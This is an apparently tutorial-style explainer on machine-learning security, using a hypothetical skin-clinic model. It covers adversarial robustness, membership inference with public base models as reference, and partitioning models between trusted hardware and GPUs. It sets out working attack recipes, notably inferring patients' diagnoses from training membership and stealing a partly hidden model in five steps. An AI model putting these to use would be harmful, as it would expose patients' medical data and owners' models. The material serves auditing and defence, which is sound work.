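On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues started from DINOv3, Meta's public weights, and added 4 million generated images. Their best model classified 56.42% of images correctly under attack, compared with 51.77% for the same model and method without generated images. It classified 76.30% of unaltered images correctly. The limit on the attack's changes to an image was 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit, so the results on the two datasets aren't directly comparable.

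Using the diffusion model's features directly would take less computation. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a small classifier on these features without adversarial training, though it reports that the result is less robust than the best adversarially trained models. Huang and colleagues found that this kind of classifier depends heavily on random noise at inference, and that its accuracy fell substantially when the attack averaged over that noise.

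Models fine-tuned from a public model can inherit its weaknesses, but its publisher could help defend all of them. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) proposes adjusting a public model once so that models fine-tuned from it for different tasks resist attacks prepared on the original.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The attacks limit the change to each colour value, while the guarantees limit the total distance across the image, and this difference favours the attacker. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker changes every one by 8/255, the total distance is $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 12.2$. That is 24 times the radius of 0.5 at which Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of images, and four times the largest radius in their table. A distance of 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each colour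 value by a third of one brightness step.

Robustness within a radius of 0.5 is still useful. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks limited to that distance often make undefended classifiers wrong almost every time. But the backbone attack, with the limits that researchers usually allow, makes changes well outside that radius, as does rotating or cropping a photograph.

Adversarial training defends against these larger changes, but without a guarantee. The 72.03% on CIFAR-10 is accuracy under AutoAttack, and a better attack could lower it. AutoAttack had access to the model's weights, so the figure doesn't depend on keeping the weights or the choice of base secret.

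Fernhill would find both defences harder to assemble than the published results suggest. A generator trained on everyday photographs may smooth away a mole's irregular edge or invent a new one. The guarantees would still be valid, but Fernhill would probably get them for fewer photographs. It could instead train a generator on its own 9,000 photographs, though it would have to pay for training and make sure the generated images didn't reproduce its patients' moles.

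## Using the public base model to test whether a record was in the training data

Some attackers are more interested in the patients whose records Fernhill trained its model on than in copying or fooling the model. Suppose Fernhill also fine-tunes a public language model on 10,000 referral letters, all about patients who were later diagnosed with melanoma. An insurer that has an applicant's old referral letter could then learn that the applicant had melanoma by working out that the letter was in the training set.

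### Subtracting what the public model already predicts

A model usually predicts its training data better than other text. The simplest membership test therefore measures the private model's loss on a record, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the record's tokens, and treats a low loss as a sign of membership. But common text has a low loss in every competent model. For example, "Thank you for seeing this patient" is easy to predict whether or not the letter containing it was in the training data.

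The public base model shows how predictable a text was before fine-tuning. For a text $x$ with $T$ tokens, the corrected score is

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{priv}}(x)-\log p_{\text{pub}}(x)\Big]=L_{\text{pub}}(x)-L_{\text{priv}}(x)$$

| Text | Loss, public model | Loss, private model | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Rare record | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

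An attacker who uses only the private model's loss picks the stock phrase as the more likely training record, because its loss is 1.0 and the rare record's is 2.0. With the corrected score, the attacker picks the rare record instead, because fine-tuning made each of its tokens about $e^{2.0}=7.4$ times as probable on average, compared with only 1.1 times for the phrase.

The attacker needs the private model's probability for every token, which many services don't return. The score also fails if the public model was trained on the same record, since both models then predict it well. It can't be applied directly to Fernhill's image classifier, because ResNet-50's original last layer gives no probability for melanoma. The attacker has to train other models for comparison, but can start them from ResNet-50.

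### From shadow models to likelihood ratios

The original approach to membership inference, which Shokri and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares the target model with shadow models that the attacker trains on similar data for the same task. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so they can train a classifier to distinguish a model's outputs on training records from its outputs on other records. They then apply that classifier to the target's outputs.

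Later attacks judge each record separately. In the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and others published in 2022, the attacker trains many reference models on random subsets of a dataset, so that each record is in some subsets and not in others. For each record, they fit one normal curve to the scores from models trained with it and another to the scores from models trained without it. They then ask which curve better explains the target's score $s$:

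$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

The spread of a letter's loss across models trained without it matters as much as the average. A loss 0.3 below the average is quite suspicious if the standard deviation is 0.1, but means little if the standard deviation is 0.3.

A version of LiRA that needs less computation uses only models trained without the record. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* that this version ranks texts exactly as the corrected score does if there is one reference model and the attacker assumes the same spread for every text. Subtracting the base model's loss is therefore a form of LiRA that skips nearly all of the training. Mireshghallah and others used a single reference model in 2022 to attack small language models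 that fill in missing words. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) note in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that relying on one reference model makes such an attack less precise.

Using the public base model also takes very little compute. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) runs each text once through the fine-tuned model and once through its public base, while two earlier attacks needed about 42 and 101 runs. It compares the two models' probabilities only at tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the pretrained base as its reference and compares losses token by token.

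### Why false positives matter so much

Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. But the insurer needs to know how far it can trust a "yes" about one applicant, which the AUC doesn't measure.

Suppose the insurer holds letters about 10,000 applicants, of which 100 were in Fernhill's training set. A threshold that catches 60% of members (the true-positive rate) and wrongly flags 10% of non-members (the false-positive rate) produces 60 correct accusations and 990 false ones. A stricter threshold that catches only 10% of members but flags 0.1% of non-members produces 10 correct and about 10 false. The stricter threshold is far more dangerous to the people it identifies because about half of its accusations are correct, compared with about 6%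 for the first.

An average score can hide an attack that reliably identifies only a few members. An attacker who identified 1% of members with certainty and guessed about everyone else would be right 50.25% of the time on a balanced test. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate alongside the AUC, as many recent papers do.

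### Tests on pretraining data

To score an attack, researchers have to know what the model was trained on. They know this for Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the Pile, a public text collection with separate training and test sets. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any type of text except GitHub code. On the whole Pile, the AUC for the largest model was 0.513 using raw loss and 0.558 using loss corrected by a reference model.

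The correction was weaker here than it might be for Fernhill's letters, because a model trained from random weights has no public predecessor. Duan and colleagues had to use somebody else's model as the reference. They tried several and kept the best, but most performed poorly. They explain that a good reference model should be trained on the same kind of text but not the same texts, which is hard to arrange when everyone collects training data from the web.

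They also suggest why it is so hard to tell whether a record was used in pretraining. The models go through an enormous dataset only about once, and records outside the training data share much of their text with records in it. In the Pile's medical papers, 41% of the seven-word sequences in an average test document also occur somewhere in the training data.

Earlier studies had reported AUCs above 0.7, often using older documents as members and newer ones as non-members. Duan and colleagues imitated this by replacing their Wikipedia non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards. The corrected score's AUC for the same largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, because the attack was partly detecting the age of the text.

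Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, separated members from non-members using blind baselines, which never consult a model, and beat the best published attack on all eight test sets they examined. WikiMIA, for example, contrasts Wikipedia pages from before 2017 with pages from after 2023. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best attack identified 43.2% of members, while a simple classifier that counts words identified 94.7% and a search for dates in the text identified 52.3%. On some of the other test sets, the margin was tiny, but an attack that can't beat a blind baseline gives no evidence that the model leaks anything.

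An attack also has to be compared with a blind baseline at the right threshold. In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), a blind classifier, which does not query the model, reached an AUC of 0.79 on GitHub code, nearly the 0.81 that raw loss achieved. But at a strict threshold the blind classifier identified no members, while raw loss identified 37.2%. Differences in style between members and non-members explain most of the AUC on this data, but they don't obviously explain the members that raw loss identified at the strict threshold.

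Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test with Pythia, whose developers shuffled the training data and saved the model at intervals. The test compares text used before a given save with text used after it. Only the first group was in that version's training data, and the groups don't otherwise differ systematically. Blind classifiers couldn't tell them apart. None of six published attacks, run on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, had an AUC significantly above 0.5. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the test could have missed a slight leak, and it didn't include attacks that use reference models.

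Hayes and colleagues tested whether those weak results came from weak attacks. They pretrained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and ran LiRA with 128 reference models per target. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but for models trained once through a dataset of the usual size, the highest AUC was 0.699, and the largest model had an AUC of 0.553. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA most confidently classified as members of one training set, 713 were members.

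No ordinary attacker can pretrain 128 models, so these figures suggest a rough upper limit for attacks that use less compute under similar conditions. Correctly identifying a record as training data also didn't mean that the model would reproduce its text. The researchers estimated that, of the 713 members, even the easiest would take over 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence.

### The public checkpoint as a reference

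The closest test of the public-base method on a real training run came in October 2026. Banaei and colleagues used OLMo 2 1B, an open model for which Ai2 publishes the data, the training order and a checkpoint from before the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining. They made 7,814 pairs of documents of similar length and difficulty, randomly chose one document from each pair, and repeated that last stage with the chosen documents inserted. Ai2's own run, identical except for the text those documents replaced, provided a model trained without them.

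For documents that the model had not met before and that went in once, raw loss had an AUC of 0.519. The results depended heavily on the reference model:

| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public checkpoint from before the stage | 0.603 | 2.8% | 87 |
| Ai2's run with the data in another order | 0.745 | 8.2% | 14 |
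| Ai2's otherwise identical run | 0.767 | 16.5% | 13 |

The middle column assumes that the attacker sets a separate threshold for each source of text. With a single threshold for all sources, even an attack using the identical run identified only 3.8% of members. Outsiders can't normally obtain that run, and the public checkpoint they can download gives little confidence here about whether any single document was in the training data.

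The checkpoint's main weakness is that it predates all the inserted text, not just the document in question. The model got better at scientific papers in general after training on some of them. Papers it never trained on gained 0.042 in log-probability per token compared with Ai2's run, while being in the training data added only 0.023. A similar effect could ruin the insurer's test, because fine-tuning on 10,000 referral letters makes every referral letter more predictable. This effect might account for the rare record's whole score of 2.0 in the example. To find out, the insurer would need similar letters that it knows Fernhill didn't use.

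Testing several documents together gives stronger evidence than testing one. When Banaei and colleagues averaged the scores of ten documents, the AUC with the public checkpoint rose from 0.603 to 0.771. A publisher asking whether a model was trained on its archive can therefore get a more reliable answer than someone asking about one article. The publisher still needs comparable texts from outside the training data, because averaging doesn't remove the effect of the model's general improvement on the subject.

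Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, got somewhat better results without any reference model. They tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, and the best two tied with an average AUC of 0.68. One of these just divides a text's loss by its compressed size. That method reached only 0.517 in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, where members and non-members were equally hard to predict. Shi and colleagues matched their texts on quality, date and vocabulary where they could, but not on how hard they were to predict, so part of the 0.68 may reflect that difference instead of membership. Much of the success also came from curated mathematics problems, which were far easier to detect than other data.

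### Why fine-tuning data is more exposed

Fernhill's letters are easier for an attacker to test for than pretraining data, because the dataset is small and Fernhill would probably train on it several times. The attacker can also download the exact model Fernhill started from.

Repeating a record in the training data makes it much easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers more than once, and the average effect on the model grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. With the identical run as a reference, the share of members detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. These percentages are uncertain because each group had only about 100 pairs, so one or two papers determined the threshold.

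Hayes and colleagues saw the same tendency when they trained a model for ten passes over its dataset. LiRA's AUC was 0.573 after the first pass and 0.797 after the tenth. At very low false-positive rates, however, the attack sometimes identified fewer members after later passes, so a higher AUC didn't always mean more confident identifications.

Both experiments concern pretraining, so they support the worry about fine-tuning only by analogy. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests fine-tuning directly, using a model with 0.6 billion weights that writes by filling in gaps. Fine-tuning made five passes over 1,000 texts from each of six sources. At strict thresholds, attacks that used trained classifiers identified substantially more members than an attack that used the ratio of the fine-tuned model's loss to the base model's. A model that withstands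 the loss-ratio attack could therefore still leak membership to a better one.

Training the model further on other data removes only part of the evidence. When Banaei and colleagues put both versions of OLMo through Ai2's full recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

### Whether laboratory results hold for public models

Researchers usually attack models they trained themselves, often quickly and on small datasets. In *SecurityNet*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) checked whether the results apply to models that others had published. They collected 910 public image classifiers and ran several membership attacks on those trained on standard datasets.

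Earlier papers reported attacks that did much better than guessing on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. On well-trained public models for the same datasets, an attack based on the model's confidence in the correct label had an average AUC of about 0.565. Attacks that trained a small neural network on the model's outputs mostly did no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the public models' higher accuracy on new images and smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

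Researchers' own models can also make membership inference seem like less of a threat than it is. Among CIFAR-10 classifiers with a similar gap between training and test accuracy, poorly trained ones from security research seemed less vulnerable than well-trained ones. Zhang and colleagues took the poorly trained models from work on adversarial inputs because they could find no published target models from membership inference papers. Public models weren't generally safe. Attacks on nearly all the classifiers for CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, had an AUC above 0.8.

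Fernhill can't estimate its own risk from these figures. Its 9,000 mole photographs are a small, specialised set, like the bird dataset, but it has only six classes and far more photographs in each. Zhang and colleagues also assumed an attacker who already held part of the training data, so their test was harsher than what Fernhill would face from most outsiders. They report only AUCs, which measure average performance, so an attacker could still identify a few patients with confidence even if the AUC is near 0.5.

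### Auditing a model before release

Fernhill can run the test on its own model, with advantages that no attacker has. It knows exactly which records it used, and it can create fair non-members by setting some aside at random before training:

1. Fernhill chooses 1,000 of its letters at random and leaves them out of the fine-tuning data. It does this by patient, so that the training set doesn't contain another letter about the same person.
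2. It fine-tunes the model on the rest and computes the corrected score for the 1,000 held-out letters and for 1,000 training letters.
3. It sets the threshold so that 10 held-out letters exceed it, a false-positive rate of 1%.
4. It counts the training letters above the threshold.

If about 10 training letters exceed the threshold, this attack does no better than chance. If 150 do, an attacker with similar access could identify 15% of the patients at that error rate. A threshold set for a 0.1% error rate would depend on a single held-out letter, so Fernhill would need a larger held-out set to measure the attack reliably at that rate.

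Fernhill can strengthen the audit by fine-tuning more copies of the public model on different random subsets of its letters and using them as LiRA's reference models. These copies also learn the style of referral letters, which removes most of the distortion from comparing with the untouched base model. Fine-tuning them takes far less compute than pretraining new models. Fernhill can also match the audit to what an attacker would see, such as only the final answers, or the exposed part of a model split between secure hardware and an ordinary processor.

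If the audit finds a leak, Fernhill can train for fewer passes over the letters or remove duplicates, both of which tend to weaken these attacks. If it finds no leak, that result applies only to the attacks it tried and the exact wording of the letters. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with words of similar meaning and set a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members. At that threshold, the corrected score flagged only 4.0% of the altered scientific papers and 8.2% of the altered Wikipedia articles. Fernhill's audit could therefore fail to flag a reworded letter that still contains a patient's diagnosis.

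## Splitting a model between secure hardware and an ordinary graphics processor

A clinic that can read the memory of one of Fernhill's tablets has access to more than the model's answers. It can copy the weights, subtract those of the public ResNet-50 to find what fine-tuning changed, and use the model's full probabilities to test whether a patient's photograph was in the training set.

Fernhill could prevent this by running the whole model inside a TEE, but the model would then be very slow. Zhang, Gong and colleagues measured the slowdown on a desktop computer with Intel's SGX in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023). ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, classified 289 images a second on an ordinary graphics processor and 7.7 inside the TEE. VGG16 fell from 103 images a second to 1.6. Tablets and phones also have little secure memory. *AttestLLM* (2025) puts the secure memory in Arm's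 TrustZone at 10 to 32 MB. ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights take up 102 MB at four bytes each, and 25.6 MB even at one byte each.

Some graphics processors now have built-in secure hardware. One of them, Nvidia's H100, cost about $30,000 in June 2024, according to Li and colleagues, over 15 times as much as a powerful consumer card. Many designers have therefore tried to protect models on ordinary devices by putting only part of the model in the trusted execution environment (TEE).

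### Five ways to hide part of a model

An image classifier alternates between linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results, and non-linear layers. The most common non-linear layer, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Non-linear layers account for only about 1.5% of the computation, so a TEE can run them with little slowdown. The linear layers do the rest of the computation and contain nearly all the weights.

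Zhang and colleagues sorted the published schemes into five families and tested one system from each, using the settings that its designers had recommended:

| What the owner hides | System | Part in the TEE during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Deep layers, near the output | DarkneTZ | the last layer |
| Shallow layers, near the input | Serdab | the first four layers |
| Large weights | Magnitude | the largest 1% of weights, and the ReLU layers |
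| Random middle layers | SOTER | 20% of the layers |
| Non-linear layers | ShadowNet | all the ReLU layers |

SOTER and ShadowNet also disguise the weights they leave outside the TEE. SOTER multiplies the weights of each exposed layer by a secret number, and the TEE divides the layer's output by the same number. ShadowNet adds random masks to the filters in its linear layers and shuffles their order.

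Each design started from an observation about which part of a network matters most. DarkneTZ found that the last layers revealed the most about which examples were in the training data, while Magnitude found that a model stops working if noise corrupts a few of its largest weights. The shared claim is that an attacker who reads the exposed part learns hardly more than the model's answers reveal. Testing this claim on Serdab is slightly unfair, because Serdab was designed to stop a cloud server from reconstructing a user's input, not to protect the model from its user.

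### Rebuilding the model from its exposed part

Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker a public model and very few queries. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker works out the private model's architecture from the exposed layers and the answers.
2. They download a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
3. They overwrite its weights with the exposed private weights wherever they have them. For ShadowNet, they first undo the disguise by comparing the weights with the public ones.
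4. They send the private model some images and train the surrogate on the labels it returns. The number of queries is under 1% of the number of training images, so fewer than 500 for CIFAR-10.
5. To test a record for membership, they run it through the surrogate, which gives them the probabilities that the private model withholds. A second classifier, trained on data whose membership the attacker knows, turns these into a yes or no.

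The third step is what the designers had not tested. Let $m$ be 1 for every exposed weight and 0 for every hidden one. The surrogate then starts with the weights

$$W_{\text{start}} = W_{\text{pub}} + m\odot\Delta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so its distance from the private model is only $(1-m)\odot\Delta$, the hidden part of the fine-tuning difference. An attacker who fills the gaps with random numbers has to learn the hidden layers from nothing. An attacker who sees only the answers starts from $W_{\text{pub}}$ and has to learn all of $\Delta$.

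If Fernhill hides only its last layer, as DarkneTZ did in the test, the clinic can read 23.5 million weights that Fernhill has adapted to moles and lacks only 12,294. The clinic can photograph 90 moles, record the tablet's diagnoses, and train a new last layer on features that already separate the six diagnoses.

Zhang and colleagues attacked three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG16) on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the similar STL10, and UTKFace, a set of portraits that the models classified by race into four categories. The table shows the average over these 12 combinations as a multiple of the black-box baseline, followed by the raw results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

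| Protection | Surrogate's accuracy, average | Surrogate's accuracy, ResNet-18 | Membership accuracy, average | Membership accuracy, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.28× | 95.91% | 1.39× | 70.37% |
| DarkneTZ | 3.92× | 87.55% | 1.28× | 65.01% |
| Serdab | 4.03× | 93.94% | 1.34× | 66.59% |
| Magnitude | 3.91× | 89.92% | 1.25× | 59.12% |
| SOTER | 3.76× | 92.61% | 1.16× | 52.67% |
| ShadowNet | 4.28× | 91.58% | 1.39× | 69.53% |
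| Whole model in the TEE | 1.00× | 19.88% | 1.00× | 50.00% |

None of the five schemes limited model stealing to near the baseline level, and ShadowNet on average did no better than leaving the model unprotected. The surrogates also helped attackers make adversarial images. Against the same ResNet-18 model, images made on the surrogates for DarkneTZ, Magnitude, SOTER and ShadowNet succeeded more than 99% of the time, compared with 9% for those made on the baseline attacker's surrogate.

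The membership multiples are small because random guessing is right half the time, so no attack can exceed 2×. An average of 1.39× means about 69.5% of the verdicts were right. The private models in this part of the study were badly overfitted, which makes membership easier to detect. For example, the ResNet-18 model for CIFAR-100 was right on 99.99% of its training images but only 61.69% of new ones. More carefully trained models would probably leak less, as the well-trained public classifiers in *SecurityNet* did.

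### Hiding a larger part

An owner could respond by moving more of the model into the TEE. Zhang and colleagues increased the hidden share step by step until the attacks did no better than the baseline, and recorded how much of the computation the TEE then had to do:

| Family | To stop stealing | To stop membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Deep layers | 82.13% | 16.51% |
| Shallow layers | 94.88% | 68.46% |
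| Large weights | 90.60% | 56.05% |
| Random middle layers | 95.42% | 42.28% |

Splitting a model saves hardly any time if the TEE still has to do 82% of the work. Hiding the deep layers was much more effective against membership inference, the attack DarkneTZ was designed to counter.

Individual results also differ widely from the averages. For AlexNet, an owner hiding deep layers had to put the entire network in the TEE on CIFAR-10, but only 39.44% of the computation on STL10. Li and colleagues, who extended the study to two more architectures, found two cases where the recommended setting worked, both with Magnitude's version of a ResNet-34. The surrogate reached 14.31% on CIFAR-10, against a baseline of 12.07%, and 45.87% on UTKFace, against a baseline of 46.16%. Nobody could have predicted this from the network's design. Fernhill would have to attack its own model at every setting to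 find a safe one, and repeat the work whenever it retrained.

### Training only what the TEE will hold

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to owners training the whole network on private data before deciding which parts to hide. By then, training has changed nearly every weight, so the weights left outside the secure hardware contain some of $\Delta$. The fix is to choose the exposed weights first and never train them on private data. $\Delta$ is then exactly zero for those weights, and an attacker who reads them gets only weights that were already public.

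An earlier system, eNNclave, used the simplest split, with public layers outside the TEE and a privately trained last layer inside it. In Zhang and colleagues' test, its accuracy fell by 34% on average, because frozen features from a general dataset often suit a specialised task badly.

TEESlice also keeps a frozen public network, the backbone, outside the TEE, but adds small private layers all the way along it. These slices take the output of one backbone layer, adapt it to the owner's task and add the result to the input of a later one. Training proceeds in two stages:

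1. The owner connects every pair of backbone layers that are fewer than three steps apart with a slice, each 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds into. Every slice has a scaling factor $\alpha$ that controls how much it contributes. The owner trains the slices and their factors together on the private data, with a penalty for complexity that pushes unhelpful factors towards zero.
2. The owner removes slices with a factor below 0.05 and retrains. As long as the model keeps at least 99% of the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned model, the owner goes on removing the slices with the smallest factors and retraining. If accuracy is too low, the owner only retrains in that round.

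Pruning affects the overhead but not how much of the model is exposed, because every remaining slice goes into the TEE. Unlike with the older schemes, the owner therefore doesn't need to attack the model to find a safe setting.

### Masking the data that passes between the processors

Hiding a layer's weights doesn't protect them if an attacker can see the layer's inputs and outputs. If a clinic could see the 2,048 features that enter Fernhill's last layer and the six scores that leave it, 2,049 suitable photographs would give it enough equations to solve for all 12,294 weights. TEESlice passes data between the TEE and the graphics processor at many points, so it has to hide that data as well.

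It does this with a one-time pad, a random mask used only once. The TEE rounds the values $h$ to 8-bit integers, adds a random $r$, and takes the remainder after division by a large prime $p$. The graphics processor applies the public linear layer $g$ to the masked values, and the TEE removes the mask's effect:

$$g(h) = g\big((h + r) \bmod p\big) - g(r) \pmod p$$

With $p = 101$, a layer that multiplies by 3, a true value of 7 and a mask of 50, the graphics processor receives 7 + 50 = 57 and returns 3 × 57 mod 101 = 70. The TEE subtracts 3 × 50 mod 101 = 49 and gets 21, which is 3 × 7. Every masked value from 0 to 100 is equally likely whatever the true value was, so the masked value reveals nothing about it to the graphics processor. Masking works only for linear layers, so the backbone's ReLU layers have to run in the TEE.

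A dishonest device owner could also change the results the graphics processor returns. TEESlice can check them with a method Freivalds published in 1977. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, the TEE picks a random vector $s$ and computes $Ws$ in advance. When the graphics processor returns $y^{\mathsf T}$, which should equal $h^{\mathsf T}W$ for input $h$, the TEE checks that $y^{\mathsf T}s = h^{\mathsf T}(Ws)$. With a 512 × 512 matrix, the check takes 1,024 multiplications, while recomputing the layer would take 262,144.

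The TEE also needs $g(r)$ for every mask, and computing it takes as much work as running the layer. Either the TEE computes it beforehand, while the device is idle, or the owner's server computes it and sends the results. The linear layers of ResNet-18 produce about 2.5 million values for a 224 × 224 photograph, so at four bytes each, the $g(r)$ values for one photograph take up about 10 MB, and those for a hundred photographs take up about a gigabyte. Fernhill ships tablets to clinics because their internet connections are poor, so downloading this much would be difficult.

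Several reviewers of Zhang and colleagues' paper worried that a TEE would run out of masks under heavy use. The researchers replied that a device could request a new batch when fewer than 5% were left, and that nobody can break the encryption as long as the masks are never reused.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, show what can happen if designers save work at this point. Some systems precompute a small set of $K$ masks with their corrections, and make each new mask as a random combination of them:

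$$r = \alpha_1 r_1 + \dots + \alpha_K r_K$$

The corrections combine in the same way, so the TEE can get each one with little computation. But if $K$ is 10 and the data has 4,096 values, the masks vary in only 10 of 4,096 possible directions. The mask therefore always cancels out in at least 4,086 independent combinations of the values. An attacker who collects enough masked data can work out these combinations and use them to bypass the mask.

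Saini and colleagues exploited reused masks to recover the secret ordering of the weights in TransLinkGuard, a system for language models. The attack took about six minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B and needed no public model for comparison. A related attack on reused masks let them tamper with results in SOTER and TSQP without detection. Neither attack breaks TEESlice as its designers describe it, because that design uses fresh masks, but a company could easily introduce the same flaw by reusing masks to save resources.

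### Accuracy and speed

Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-18 as the backbone throughout, even when the model they were replacing was an AlexNet or a VGG16. Leaving out AlexNet, which is weaker than the backbone, TEESlice lost 0.34% of the original accuracy on average. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary fine-tuned ResNet-18:

| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-18 | TEESlice |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.47% | 93.65% |
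| CIFAR-100 | 79.94% | 76.79% |
| STL10 | 87.51% | 86.22% |
| UTKFace | 86.97% | 88.24% |

Three of the four results are worse, and all three fall below the 99% minimum set for the pruning. The researchers claim no loss of accuracy because a statistical test found no significant difference. But a test on so few cases could easily miss a loss of one or two points, so Fernhill should expect a small loss.

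The trusted execution environment (TEE) did 4.95% of the computation on average, compared with at least 82% in the older schemes when they had to prevent model stealing. If the owner only wants to prevent membership inference, the reduction in TEE computation compared with hiding deep layers is smaller, about a factor of three.

On the desktop computer, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images a second, on average 18 times as many as with the whole model in the TEE. The VGG16 cases account for much of that average, and part of their gain probably comes from replacing a slow network with a faster one. TEESlice was 6 to 8.5 times as fast as a ResNet-18 entirely inside the TEE, but still about four to six times slower than an unprotected ResNet-18. Work on the graphics processor took only 2.84% of the running time. The rest was spent running slices (40.49%), moving data (35.61%) and computing the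 backbone's non-linear layers (20.96%). These timings exclude preparing the masks.

### Whether TEESlice reaches the baseline

Membership inference against TEESlice was right exactly 50.00% of the time in every case, the same as guessing. Stealing averaged 1.23 times the baseline, far below the 3.76 of the best older scheme but not equal to it, and it varied with the dataset:

| Dataset | ResNet-18, whole model in TEE | ResNet-18, TEESlice | VGG16, whole model in TEE | VGG16, TEESlice |
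|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.88% | 31.40% | 14.62% | 30.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.41% | 10.90% | 10.93% | 9.78% |
| STL10 | 21.66% | 29.19% | 18.97% | 32.92% |
| UTKFace | 45.41% | 51.95% | 45.46% | 48.37% |

Across Li and colleagues' 20 cases, the average was 1.32 times the baseline, and the surrogate did better against TEESlice than against a fully hidden model in 15 cases. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to go in one direction, gives a p-value of about 0.01. The evidence is weaker than that p-value implies because the cases share datasets and a backbone, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

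Zhang and colleagues applied the same test to attacks with 50 to 30,000 queries, got a p-value of 0.81, and concluded that there is no difference. They show the most detailed results for CIFAR-100, the only dataset on which surrogates usually did worse against TEESlice.

The excess likely comes from differences between the two attacks. TEESlice replaces the original private model with a different one, and the attacker starts from a different public network. The exposed weights can't explain the excess because they are public. In one test, the attacker ignored the slices and started from the plain public ResNet-18. Against the TEESlice model that replaced VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 25.65%, compared with 14.62% for the baseline attacker, who started from a public VGG16. The ResNet-18 attack uses only a downloaded model and the private model's answers, so putting the entire TEESlice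 model in the TEE wouldn't stop it.

If this is right, TEESlice does hide everything private in the weights, and the black-box baseline is less fixed than it appears in the comparison, because it depends on which model the owner deploys and which public model the attacker picks. The researchers tried three starting networks in each of the 12 cases. An attacker who happened to choose the best one each time would have averaged 1.47 times the baseline, although the baseline attacker had no such choice.

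The number and position of the remaining slices could also leak information, since pruning depends on the private data. When Zhang and colleagues told their attacker exactly where the slices were, the attacker gained no consistent advantage over knowing only the backbone.

A frozen backbone may make adversarial inputs easier to prepare. The backbone attack that Arakelyan and colleagues studied disturbs the public model's features directly and doesn't need a good surrogate. TEESlice leaves those public layers unchanged, although its slices alter the features that pass between them. Zhang and colleagues made their adversarial images on surrogates, and these fooled TEESlice's version of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 only 15% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure the risk from the backbone attack.

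### What the baseline leaves open

Even a perfect split leaves the attacker with black-box access, and the figures for black-box access are for attackers whose number of queries is less than 1% of the training set's size. That limit is a strange one to assume for a tablet, because the clinic has the device and can query the model all night, and Fernhill can't monitor the queries as it could on its own server.

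TEESlice's ResNet-18 version for CIFAR-10 processed 64 images a second, so 5,000 queries would take 78 seconds. Raj and colleagues needed only 5,000 labels to make a copy that agreed with a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 on 93.80% of CIFAR-10's test images. Their attacker also started from a much stronger public model than Zhang and colleagues' did. The 19.88% baseline therefore comes from a weak attacker. If a stronger attacker could reach 60% from the model's answers alone, the unprotected ResNet-18's 95.91% would be only 1.6 times the baseline instead of 4.8.

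Fernhill could have the TEE count queries, but it would struggle to choose a limit. A clinic that photographs 50 moles a day makes more than 90 queries in two days and 5,000 in 100 days. A detector such as HODA could tell unusual queries from ordinary ones, but it needs 11 copies of the model, and the TEE can barely hold one. Supplying masks from Fernhill's server would limit the number of queries automatically, since each photograph uses up some of the masks.

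Later designs account for a stronger attacker. *MirageNet* (2026) assumes the attacker may have the public version of the model and up to 10% of the training data, which for Fernhill would be 900 photographs.

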